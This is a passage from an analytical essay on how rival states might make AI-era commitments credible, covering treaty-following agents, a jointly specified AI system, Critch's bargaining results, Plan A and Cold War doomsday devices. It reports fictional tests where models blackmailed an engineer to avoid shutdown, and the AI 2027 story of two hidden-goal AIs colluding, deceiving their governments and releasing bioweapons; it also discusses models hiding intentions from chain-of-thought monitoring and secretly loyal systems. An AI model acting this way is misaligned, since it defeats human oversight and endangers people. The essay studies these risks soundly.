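The Vienna rules are only defaults, so the parties can reduce these differences by writing their own. They can define difficult terms and name a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, set up its own tribunal. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any dispute arises, which would give the agents decisions to reason from. But its rulings might drift from what the states intended, and a state that disliked them might leave the treaty. A treaty could also adopt the simpler rule in O'Keefe's contract, which was to choose the reading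 that restricts the agents most, but the agents would then refuse more often.

### Can models interpret treaties?

The Jessup is an international law competition in which student teams argue an invented dispute between states. For its 2025 edition, the organisers let two researchers enter ten written arguments by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 without telling the judges. Charlotin and Ridi (2025), in *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, reported that these entries earned average to superior scores and a few came close to full marks. ILSA's *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025), a notice from the student association that runs the competition, called the results surprisingly competitive. But the judges noted factual errors, invented citations and superficial analysis.

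Unlike a competition entry, which argues for one side, a treaty-following agent has to decide whether its own side is in the wrong. A small experiment suggests that a model can easily become an advocate. *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, an event description from the American Society of International Law, reports that ChatGPT was asked about a spacecraft that crashed on the Moon carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. It had to say whether they were "harmful contamination" under the Outer Space Treaty. When the prompt asked it to answer as an international lawyer, its analysis was competent but unremarkable. When the prompt described the Vienna Convention's principles as cards to play before an audience of judges, its interpretation became much more persuasive. This is a single case, but it should worry B, because a government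 that had decided to break a treaty would want a persuasive argument, built from the official rules, that it was complying.

Models can also describe the right legal method without using it. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) asked ChatGPT how to identify a rule of customary law, and it correctly named the two requirements, widespread state practice and a belief among states that the law demands it. It also would not agree that custom prohibits the death penalty, even when pressed. But it then told them that ten countries of the Global South accept a rule making states responsible for the armed groups and other non-state actors they control. Its only source was a human rights centre's guidelines on the equal treatment of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which mention state control once and contain no evidence of what those ten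 governments do or believe. When challenged, ChatGPT agreed that the source was poor.

For a treaty-following agent this is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the written reasoning is one of the few things a rival could examine. If the agent's explanation doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, the explanation is weak evidence of how it will decide next time. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought can teach it to leave them out while still acting on them.

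They see two possible responses. States could accept only agents that can be shown to use the correct method, or they could test the agents on many cases until both sides are satisfied with the answers, much as people assess a judge by how consistent the rulings are. Testing is more practical today, as long as the agents do not recognise the tests.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had used to study 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o followed precedent closely. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that it resembled law students more than professional judges, because a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant had little effect on it. That might be a fault in a human judge, but it suits the tribunal model, where agents have to apply a tribunal's rulings and should follow precedent.

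Most of this evidence comes from older models. Newer ones reason far better and probably invent fewer citations, but greater skill would not make an agent impartial, and it could help the agent build a bad argument whose flaws no human reviewer can find. In 2026, specialists were still working on the central step of the decision loop, in which the agent decides whether an action is likely to violate the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* invited research on how an agent should make that decision.

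### Whose act a breach is

If one of A's agents breaks the treaty anyway, it may be legally unclear whether A has broken it. The agent is not a party to the treaty, and the law of state responsibility developed around human acts. A could blame a malfunction and deny a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore want the law to treat an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it.

They also have a technical reason. A sophisticated agent, perhaps with a hint from its government, could reason that the treaty does not apply to it because treaties bind states and it is neither a state nor part of one. Attribution would defeat this argument, and a clause naming the agents the treaty covers would leave much less room for it.

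Maas and Olasunkanmi argue against making the agent a legal person, because giving it separate standing in international law would blur the state's responsibility. They prefer to rely on the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is already responsible for what people and groups do on its instructions or under its control, whether or not it intended the harm. The same principle could apply to AI agents, since a state instructs them, supplies the computing power they run on and can switch them off.

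One obstacle is the Commission's commentary, which requires some action or omission by a human being. Maas and Olasunkanmi think a human decision to deploy or instruct the agent could satisfy this requirement. Other lawyers disagree, so the parties would be wise to settle the point in the treaty.

Attribution is useful to B only if B can find out what happened. B will soon notice if A's agents fail to deliver a promised payment, but if someone attacks B's power grid, B may be unable to prove that A's agents did it. A ban on using agents to automate AI research would be even harder to enforce, because a breach could happen entirely inside A's own networks. Once A has a decisive strategic advantage, it may not care about a legal finding against it. Attribution is therefore more likely to deter small, early breaches than the one that gives A that advantage.

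### Respect for sovereignty in a model specification

A simpler option, which requires no new treaty, is for a government to train AI systems to follow commitments it has already made. The United States, for instance, has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest suggest writing that pledge into the model specifications of American AI systems and training the systems to honor it.

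They think the clause would signal that the United States would keep valuing sovereignty, even if Americans could get around it fairly easily. The signal would probably be modest, because adding a sentence to a document is easy and a government that planned to dominate others would do it too. But if the specification is public, a rival would at least notice the clause's removal.

A modest signal can change the decision of a rival close to its threshold for war. Take the earlier rival, which was 90 percent sure that a decisive advantage was possible and 90 percent sure that the United States was ahead. Suppose the clause lowers its estimate that the United States would abuse the advantage from 28 percent to 23 percent. The overall danger then falls from about 23 percent to about 19 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the rival would prefer war.

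Patell and Guest also consider a much stronger version, in which every American system would always refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty. They doubt that this is feasible, or even desirable. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users have often elicited behaviour that developers tried to prevent. An AI might also help invent a better sensor for civilian use, which the armed forces could then use against a rival without any AI. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block a lot of useful research. A state building treaty-following agents would likewise have to either leave such a gap or give up much of the agents' value.

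### Does a trained rule hold in new situations?

Both versions depend on training, and a treaty will have to govern situations its drafters did not foresee. The available evidence on whether trained rules carry over to such situations concerns misbehaviour other than treaty violations. Researchers had found that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models.

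Researchers first trained a model on situations similar to those in the test. About 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. Yet training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering other situations, so the original test alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Anthropic's released models showed the same gap. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

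Training worked better on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent.

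For a treaty, this suggests teaching agents what the obligations are for, as well as showing them examples of compliance. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further support for this approach in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained models on documents discussing a model specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. If the same is true of treaties, B could not judge A's agents from the final training examples alone.

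But Kutasov and colleagues also found that the safety training of the earlier Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, carried over poorly to tasks in which the model acts through software tools. Treaty-following agents would mostly do such tasks. Adding tools to the training situations helped, even when the model had no use for them. The model they studied also misbehaved more when the fictional story gave the AI a name other than Claude. A trained rule may therefore depend partly on the character the model is playing, and a government could change that character by giving its agent a new name and role in a line of instructions.

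Treaties also differ from the rules in these experiments, which had moral reasons behind them. A treaty may protect one network and not the one next to it because the negotiators compromised. Explaining the treaty's purpose might not help an agent respect such a boundary, and the experiments did not test whether it would.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often a model chose to misbehave when a situation tempted it. B, however, has to worry that A's government will want a breach and repeatedly ask its agent for one. If each newly worded request had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the agent, A would have an even chance of success after about 70 requests. In practice, A could also learn from each refusal and improve the next request. A failure rate that would be excellent in a commercial product could therefore be far too high for a treaty on which B's survival depends.

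## Replacing two national systems with one jointly specified system

An agent trained to keep a treaty still works for one government, which can keep asking it to breach the treaty until it complies. Rival states could instead jointly specify the goals of one AI system and replace their own systems with it. Neither government alone would direct this system. It would also end disputes between the states' agents over what a clause means, because one system would interpret the treaty for both. Nobody has built such a system, and the case for it rests on a short passage in a forecasting scenario, some mathematics, and a few looser proposals with a similar aim.

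The background is an older debate about whether treaties could control AI. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) wrote that one side wanted regulation to slow AI down, while the other replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it. The paper itself examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, whose spread governments had failed to stop. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first AI systems to surpass people in general ability would play a pivotal part in directing civilisation. Starting from that argument, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagined two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful system together. In this scenario, if they cannot agree on how the system should settle conflicts between them, each will build its own, and the race will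 leave both with less time to make their systems safe.

### Swapping the systems in stages

The fullest account of such a replacement is a note in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of the path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the note, two states that each run a superintelligence jointly design a new one to replace both. The new system's goal is either a compromise between the states' interests or obedience to a treaty between them.

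Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the design stage was impossible in 2025 but would be easy once developers knew how to align a superintelligence. They reasoned that a method that can make a system follow a model specification could also make it follow a treaty. They expected the replacement to remain tricky, because each side has to make sure that the other is really switching over.

They argue that cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. If A's government breaks the deal when both states have replaced 30 percent of their systems, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty, as well as all of B's infrastructure. Neither state needs to trust the other's goodwill, because a government that cheats will probably lose.

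Suppose each state has 100 units of infrastructure and replaces 30 percent of it with the joint system. A's government would then command 70 units and face 130 (B's remaining 70 plus the joint system's 60), which is a strong reason not to cheat. But if A started with three times as much as B, it would command 210 units and face only 190. The table gives the share that both states must replace before a cheating A commands less than its opponents.

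| A's infrastructure compared with B's | Share replaced before A is the weaker side |
|---|---|
| Equal | Any |
| Twice as large | 25% |
| Three times as large | 33% |
| Ten times as large | 45% |

Once half the systems obey the treaty, neither state can win by force, however large its lead. Before that, if A is stronger, it could still win by force, although its advantage would be smaller than when it signed. The state that is ahead therefore gives up the most, because it loses its lead step by step. It will accept this only if it values the compromise more than the lead.

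Counting units also gives them all equal weight. A could hand over its tax offices and ports first and its missiles last, so that the 70 percent it still controlled included every weapon. The states could prevent this by replacing the most dangerous systems first or in matched pairs.

Worse, the new system could be secretly loyal to A. If A's engineers had planted such a loyalty, then at 30 percent A would command its own 100 units and 30 of B's, leaving B with 70. The balance of forces that was supposed to deter A would now favour it, and B would have installed the disloyal system itself. B is safe only if it can confirm what the new system will do in a conflict, which is much harder than confirming that both states have installed the same one.

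The treaty-following agents described earlier only refuse to take part in a breach, but this system must also act against the government whose country it runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it to hunt down secret data centres too, so a state that kept its old AI running would risk being exposed by its own infrastructure. These powers make the commitment device stronger, but they also make mistakes more dangerous. If the system had a 1 percent chance each year of falsely detecting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be nearly 10 percent, and each could lead the system to attack a government that had kept its word.

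### When the AIs strike the bargain

In the ending of *AI 2027* where neither country slows down, the United States and China replace their national AI systems with one jointly specified system, which kills nearly everyone.

By 2028 in the story, each country relies on an AI that has goals of its own and hides them. The Chinese system recognises that the American one is scheming, because it would do the same in that position. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm. In 2029 the AIs propose to end the standoff with a shared successor named Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. They design it and its hardware together, and the United States replaces its chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 is actually a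 compromise between the goals of the two AIs. It behaves well until it has enough power, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons.

In the story, inspectors can watch each country remove its old system and install the new one, so they would catch a government that kept its old AI. The monitoring still fails because they cannot see the new system's goals. The humans also depend on their own AI to check the rival's, so when the two AIs collude, no one else can expose them.

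This story is no evidence of how likely such a bargain is. The bargain requires both AIs to be misaligned, able to hide it, and able to trust each other. If only one were misaligned, the other would have reason to report a suspicious design, so the joint work would serve as a check. But rival developers use similar training methods, so their systems could easily go wrong in similar ways. The results on programs that read each other also suggest that two AIs might be able to make binding promises before their governments can. The states would therefore have to solve alignment before they negotiate through their AIs, whereas in the story they negotiate first.

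### What one system should want

Suppose alignment is solved and the joint system will pursue whatever goals the two governments write down. They still have to agree on the goals. Say the system can carry out one of three projects, worth these amounts to each state:

| Project | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| Shared | 7 | 7 |

A simple rule is to add the two values and pick the highest total. The shared project scores 14 and the others score 10 each, so the system picks the shared one. The states could give A's values more weight than B's, perhaps because A contributed more. The system still picks the shared project as long as neither state has more than 70 percent of the weight.

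This kind of weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Critch showed that when both parties hold the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto optimal policy for a joint machine amounts to maximising such a sum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A machine that served A and ignored B would also be Pareto optimal. The theorem does not specify the weights, which determine how much each state gets.

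Each state must also do at least as well under the deal as it would alone. If A could get 8 by itself, it would reject the shared project, which gives it only 7. The system could satisfy A by choosing A's favourite with a probability of one third and the shared project otherwise. A would then expect 8 and B about 4.7, which B should accept if it would do worse alone. Critch warned that this gives each side a motive to exaggerate its alternatives. A government that could get only 5 alone would claim 8 to get better terms.

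States can also gain by overstating how much they care, another danger that Critch raised. Suppose A says that its favourite is worth 15 to it. The total for that project rises to 15, which beats the 14 for the shared project, and A gets its favourite. If B makes the same claim about its own favourite, the two tie and the system tosses a coin. The real payoffs, with A's first, are then:

| | B is honest | B exaggerates |
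|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| **A exaggerates** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both states exaggerate and get 5 when honesty would have given them 7. So a system meant to solve the commitment problem can create a new one while the states are still writing its goals. Fixing each state's top score at 10 would remove the temptation to exaggerate in this example. Economists have studied how to design rules that reward honesty, but Critch left open the problem of applying this work to joint AI systems.

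### When the states disagree about the future

Rival governments usually hold different beliefs as well as different goals. Critch's main result is that when the parties disagree about what will happen, a machine that gives their interests fixed weights is generally inefficient. An efficient machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and shift weight towards whichever party has predicted events better. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to that observation.

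Suppose the system will learn whether a new type of reactor works before it chooses among the three projects, and the result doesn't affect the projects' values. A puts the probability that the reactor works at 0.9, and B puts it at 0.3. A and B start with equal weights. If the reactor works, the weights become 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. A's favourite then scores 7.5 (0.75 × 10), the shared project 7 and B's favourite 2.5, so the system picks A's favourite and B gets nothing.

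If the reactor fails, the states' weights are proportional to the probabilities they gave to failure, 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. B then has seven times A's weight and gets its preferred option.

In effect, the two states have made a bet, and each thinks its odds are good. A expects 9 from it (0.9 × 10), more than the shared project would give it. B expects 7 (0.7 × 10), exactly what the shared project would give it, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by signing. Always choosing the shared project would therefore be inefficient.

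In Critch's example, both parties gain. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each of them expects 27. Splitting the cake gives each only 20, and no robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can match that result.

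However, the state that loses the bet then has a strong reason to leave. B agreed to the rule when it expected to gain as much as it would from an even split. Once the reactor works, the joint system is about to give B nothing, and almost anything B could do alone would be better. This is the commitment problem again, caused by B's loss of influence inside the system instead of a shift in military power. The effect also compounds, so five such forecasts in a row would give A 243 times B's weight and, in practice, control of the joint system.

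The states could agree to forgo the bet and always choose the shared project. In this example, that lowers A's expected payoff by 2 and leaves B's unchanged, and B never has a reason to leave because its forecast proved wrong. Rivals who cannot bind each other to the agreement would be wise to accept that loss. They could also keep smaller bets by guaranteeing each state a minimum share.

Rival states have another reason to avoid such bets. Critch assumed that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But if A is 90 percent sure because its spies have seen the test results, B may be willing to bet only because it hasn't seen them. B should ask what A knows before it agrees to any rule that rewards good predictions. Critch suggested that a party might trade some of its weight for the other's information, but had no procedure for doing this.

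### Sharing the laboratory instead of the goals

The states could avoid having to combine their goals by building the technology together and using it separately. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging one leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. The joint laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into a version suited to each country's politics and values. The two governments would also split the computing power to run the models roughly equally, because a state that could run 10,000 times as many copies as its rival would still dominate that rival.

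Goldstein and Salib chose a joint laboratory because simpler deals looked worse. Nuclear disarmament freed money for other uses, but giving up advanced AI would also mean giving up the medicines and economic growth it could bring. The states could instead promise to share their best models. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a laggard could catch up at once, but one state might secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, with the highest pay, the top researchers and both governments' AI investment. As long as the laboratory stays ahead, each state knows that it has the best model available.

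The joint laboratory works by keeping the balance of power stable. It does not limit what either state does with its version. In the earlier example of a rising state, B preferred war only if A's chance of winning was about to rise by 25 percentage points or more. If the laboratory keeps any increase below that level, B prefers peace even if it does not believe A's promises.

Whether one joint system can replace two national ones depends on how much a state could gain from a secret project. A government could take the joint model home and have a small team improve it in secret. Sharing makes this easier in one respect, because the team would start from the frontier. Its lead might be small, since it would lack most of the country's best researchers and computing power, and the rival would have the same starting model. But where AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow. The equal split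 of computing power is also fragile, because each state could seize the machines on its own territory.

### Giving AI the last word on a few decisions

*AI 2040* (2026), known as Plan A, is a recommended course of action from the AI Futures Project, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, open their research to each other and track nearly all advanced chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, describes the ending in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are very sure their AIs are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes nuclear weapons.

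Human leaders would still set policy and make everyday decisions, but if a president or a Chinese leader tried to launch a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers, such as a breakdown of the deal or a nuclear war, come from people misusing their power, which aligned AI could prevent.

Plan A keeps the two countries' AIs separate. Alexander expects each country to give its systems its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and expects the AIs to then settle conflicts through economic bargaining too complex for people to follow. This way, nobody has to write one shared set of goals. But the plan relies on the kind of private negotiation between AIs that goes wrong in the Consensus-1 story, and the main protection against this is the decade of alignment work that comes first.

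The boundary between the layers would be hard to draw. Refusing an unprovoked nuclear launch is a clear case. But a naval blockade, a cyberattack on a power grid or a sudden expansion of robot factories might threaten B just as much, and A's leaders could call any of them ordinary policy. If the AIs control only the nuclear weapons, A may still be able to dominate B by other means, but if they can veto anything that might lead to domination, humans have little policy left to decide.

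The handover is the most speculative part of the plan. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* notes that the scenario leaves it to an epilogue, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the plan's creators would prefer a slower handover. The agreement would have to survive for about a decade first. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the plan, reports that the creators estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or is seriously damaged within ten years. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the countries adopt Plan A.

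### Who may change the system

Any shared system will need changes, because engineers will find faults and new weapons will appear that its original goals don't cover. Whoever can change the system can also change what it does for each side. In *AI 2027*, one of the models trains almost continuously, with new weights every day. If a joint system were updated that often, B could inspect it on Monday and still know little about the version running on Friday.

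If every change needs the consent of both states, A cannot rewrite the goals alone, but it can block repairs. If a fault causes the system to deliver 8 to A and 5 to B when the states had intended 7 each, A has no reason to agree to fix it. The states could have each version expire after two years unless both renew it. But expiry would return them to having no joint system, and the state that had grown stronger in the meantime could demand better terms for renewing.

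*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, argues that any tie-breaking procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and the reverse. Neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. The critique quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who shout and make threats before agreeing that both countries will ban it. The critique objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of contest with rules, and that governments will hesitate to sign one that doesn't.

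Kokotajlo replied that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even a loose arrangement with open research improves on the present. That is a fair defence of Plan A, because each country keeps its own AIs and regulates its own companies. It is a weaker defence of a jointly specified system, because if the two states disagree about an update, both are left running a system that one of them thinks is wrong, and neither has another to use.

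The states could let the system update itself within limits they had both approved. They would then need to be confident that its goals would stay the same and that it would still accept correction from both governments acting together. Because the governments are rivals, the system would also have to resist either one acting alone.

### One flaw on both sides

If two states run the same system, any hidden flaw in it affects them both. Suppose each system has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw that testing misses. If two national systems fail independently, there is a 9.75 percent chance that at least one is flawed and a 0.25 percent chance that both are. A single joint system lowers the chance that either state has a flawed system to 5 percent, but raises the chance that both do to 5 percent as well.

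The better choice depends on whether a sound system could contain a flawed one. If it could, separate systems would lead to disaster only when both were flawed, making them twenty times safer than a joint system. If a single flawed superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, the joint system is about twice as safe, because there is only one system to get right. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer may change as the systems become more capable. Similar training methods would also make the national systems fail together more often than if their flaws were independent, which would weaken the case for keeping two.

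The milder schemes share some of this risk. Goldstein and Salib's two national versions would come from one base model, and a flaw in that model could survive in both. Plan A keeps separate systems and has AIs from different companies and countries monitor each other. But it also spreads research everywhere, so a mistaken belief about how to align AI could spread too. According to the short summary, Plan A's creators worry most about a harmful design that passes every safeguard. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this kind of outcome likely. He expects people who use AI to help them work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and continue when they should stop.

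Two states that adopted a joint system could keep copies of their old national systems in case it failed. A government that planned to break the deal would want those copies too. The states could store the copies so that neither could start one without the other's consent. But in an emergency, the joint system might already control communications between them, and that consent could come too late.

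## Automatic retaliation and automatic penalties

A jointly specified system would have to make many judgements on behalf of two governments. A much simpler device carries out one response when its sensors register one kind of event, and nobody has a chance to reconsider. Strategists worked out the logic of such devices during the Cold War, while looking for ways to make nuclear threats believable. The same logic might make a promise believable if the automatic response harms the state that breaks the promise.

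### The doomsday machine

Carrying out a nuclear threat rarely makes sense once the threat has failed. Suppose B has destroyed A's cities. Firing back would not restore them and could bring a second attack, so A's surviving leaders might hold their fire. If B expects that, A's threat will not deter it. A machine that fires without human approval would remove B's doubt that A would retaliate.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could kill everyone on Earth. Its owners would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off,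 so a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would also be killing his own population.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why a sane government might want such an arrangement. If the other side understands the rule and can control its own forces, it will not attack, so the machine will never go off. But Schelling thought a government would struggle to convince anyone that it had given up control. The Soviets would expect Americans to find a way to give them "one more chance". He did not want American security to depend on performances like the one in 1959, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically".

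Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. According to a Hudson Institute account of his work, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The machine does well on the first four, but nobody can control it once it is running. Kahn wrote that a failure would kill too many people, and too automatically. Suppose the machine halves the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a war would kill everyone instead of a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths would then rise fivefold.

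Kahn also objected that many people would see building the machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and that a version leaders could switch on and off would give a few individuals the power to end the world. He thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, than buy one.

A threat can also work without being fully automatic. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) recounts Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the side making the threat cannot be sure whether it will carry it out. If B would lose 1,000 in a war and 30 by giving way, it should give way once the risk of war passes 3 percent. Troops on high alert, confused orders and accidents can create a risk of that size.

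### The Soviet system that few people knew about

In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has installed a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it. A rogue American commander sends bombers to attack, and a single explosion triggers the machine. In *Omnicide*, Ellsberg, who had been Kahn's colleague at RAND, says that the director, Stanley Kubrick, borrowed the idea from Kahn. A secret machine is as dangerous as a public one but deters nobody. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes Dr. Strangelove telling the Soviet ambassador that keeping the machine secret defeats its whole point.

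About twenty years later, the Soviet Union had a system that partly resembled it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described this system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. It worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
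2. The station's instruments check whether contact with the general staff has broken off and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station sends a launch order through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and broadcast the order for about half an hour as they fly over the missile fields. The nuclear missiles below then fire without any help from their crews.

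The Soviets tested the system on 13 November 1984. A rocket from a test site at Kapustin Yar relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team only had to carry out certain mechanical procedures. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, three officers in the bunker were to launch the rockets. If those officers could refuse, Perimeter kept a human choice but moved it to people who might be readier to fire than the leadership. The United States addressed the same fear of losing its leaders by giving some commanders advance authority to order retaliation, which Blair called its own version of the doomsday machine.

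The Soviets kept Perimeter largely secret, which is puzzling if its purpose was to deter an American attack. One explanation is that it was useful to them even if the Americans had never heard of it. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* traces the system to a fear of "decapitation", an American strike that would kill the Soviet leaders within minutes. A leader who received a doubtful warning would otherwise have had to fire at once or risk never being able to. Perimeter let him wait, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told *Wired* magazine in 2009 that preventing a hasty launch was one of its purposes. Secrecy would also have made the radio stations and rockets harder to attack. These explanations are compatible, but they rest on recollection and inference.

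### Does automation make a threat more effective?

No state has openly made an automatic nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical evidence of how a rival would respond. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) studied the question with three survey experiments in Britain.

Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In the first two studies, each participant read one version. In the third, members of Parliament read both, in random order.

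| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public (2023) | About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | 117 members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change, about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

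In the first study, the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent. The second study left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. With this weaker wording, the change in willingness to defy the threat was too small to distinguish from chance.

The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down from a machine would be easier to justify. A 9-point drop among 117 people also amounts to only about ten people. In the first study, 42 to 47 percent of the public still supported defying the threat, so the automated threat was far from irresistible.

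The experiments also left out the difficulty Schelling had stressed, which is convincing a rival that the commitment is real. Both versions told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. A real rival would have to find this out for itself and might suspect a bluff.

### Using the same logic for a promise

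A doomsday machine commits A to hurting B. To make a promise of peace believable, A needs a device that prevents it from attacking or penalizes it for attacking. Patell and Guest describe one design of each kind and present both as speculative.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an attack. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who argued in 1987 that defence had always required weapons that were also useful for offence. Better technology might change this by letting a weapon assess its circumstances before it fires. If A's arsenal consisted of such weapons, A could defend itself but could not launch a first strike, an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

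B would have to confirm that the weapons were active shields, that A could not remove the restriction, and that A was not building replacements without it. The shields would also have to make up most of A's arsenal, because otherwise A could attack with the rest. Shields that fell short of a full guarantee might still help, because B would have less to fear if a first strike with A's remaining weapons would probably fail.

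States already put locks on weapons, such as permissive action links, which are meant to stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But these locks restrain individuals, while an active shield would have to restrain the whole government. Even existing locks may be weaker than they seem. Blair reported that the American and Russian armed forces held all the codes needed to launch an all-out attack, although many people believed they needed codes from their presidents.

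Automatic degradation works through punishment. If sensors detect that A has struck first, some of A's own assets lock or destroy themselves. These could be weapons, AI systems or financial infrastructure. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to important military data centres.

In the earlier example of a rising state, A's chance of winning a war was about to reach 0.9, which would let it demand 72 a year instead of the 40 it had promised to take. Suppose that striking first would shut down enough of A's AI to cut its chance of winning to 0.5. A war would then be worth 40 a year to A (0.5 × 80), the same as keeping its promise, so A would gain nothing by starting one.

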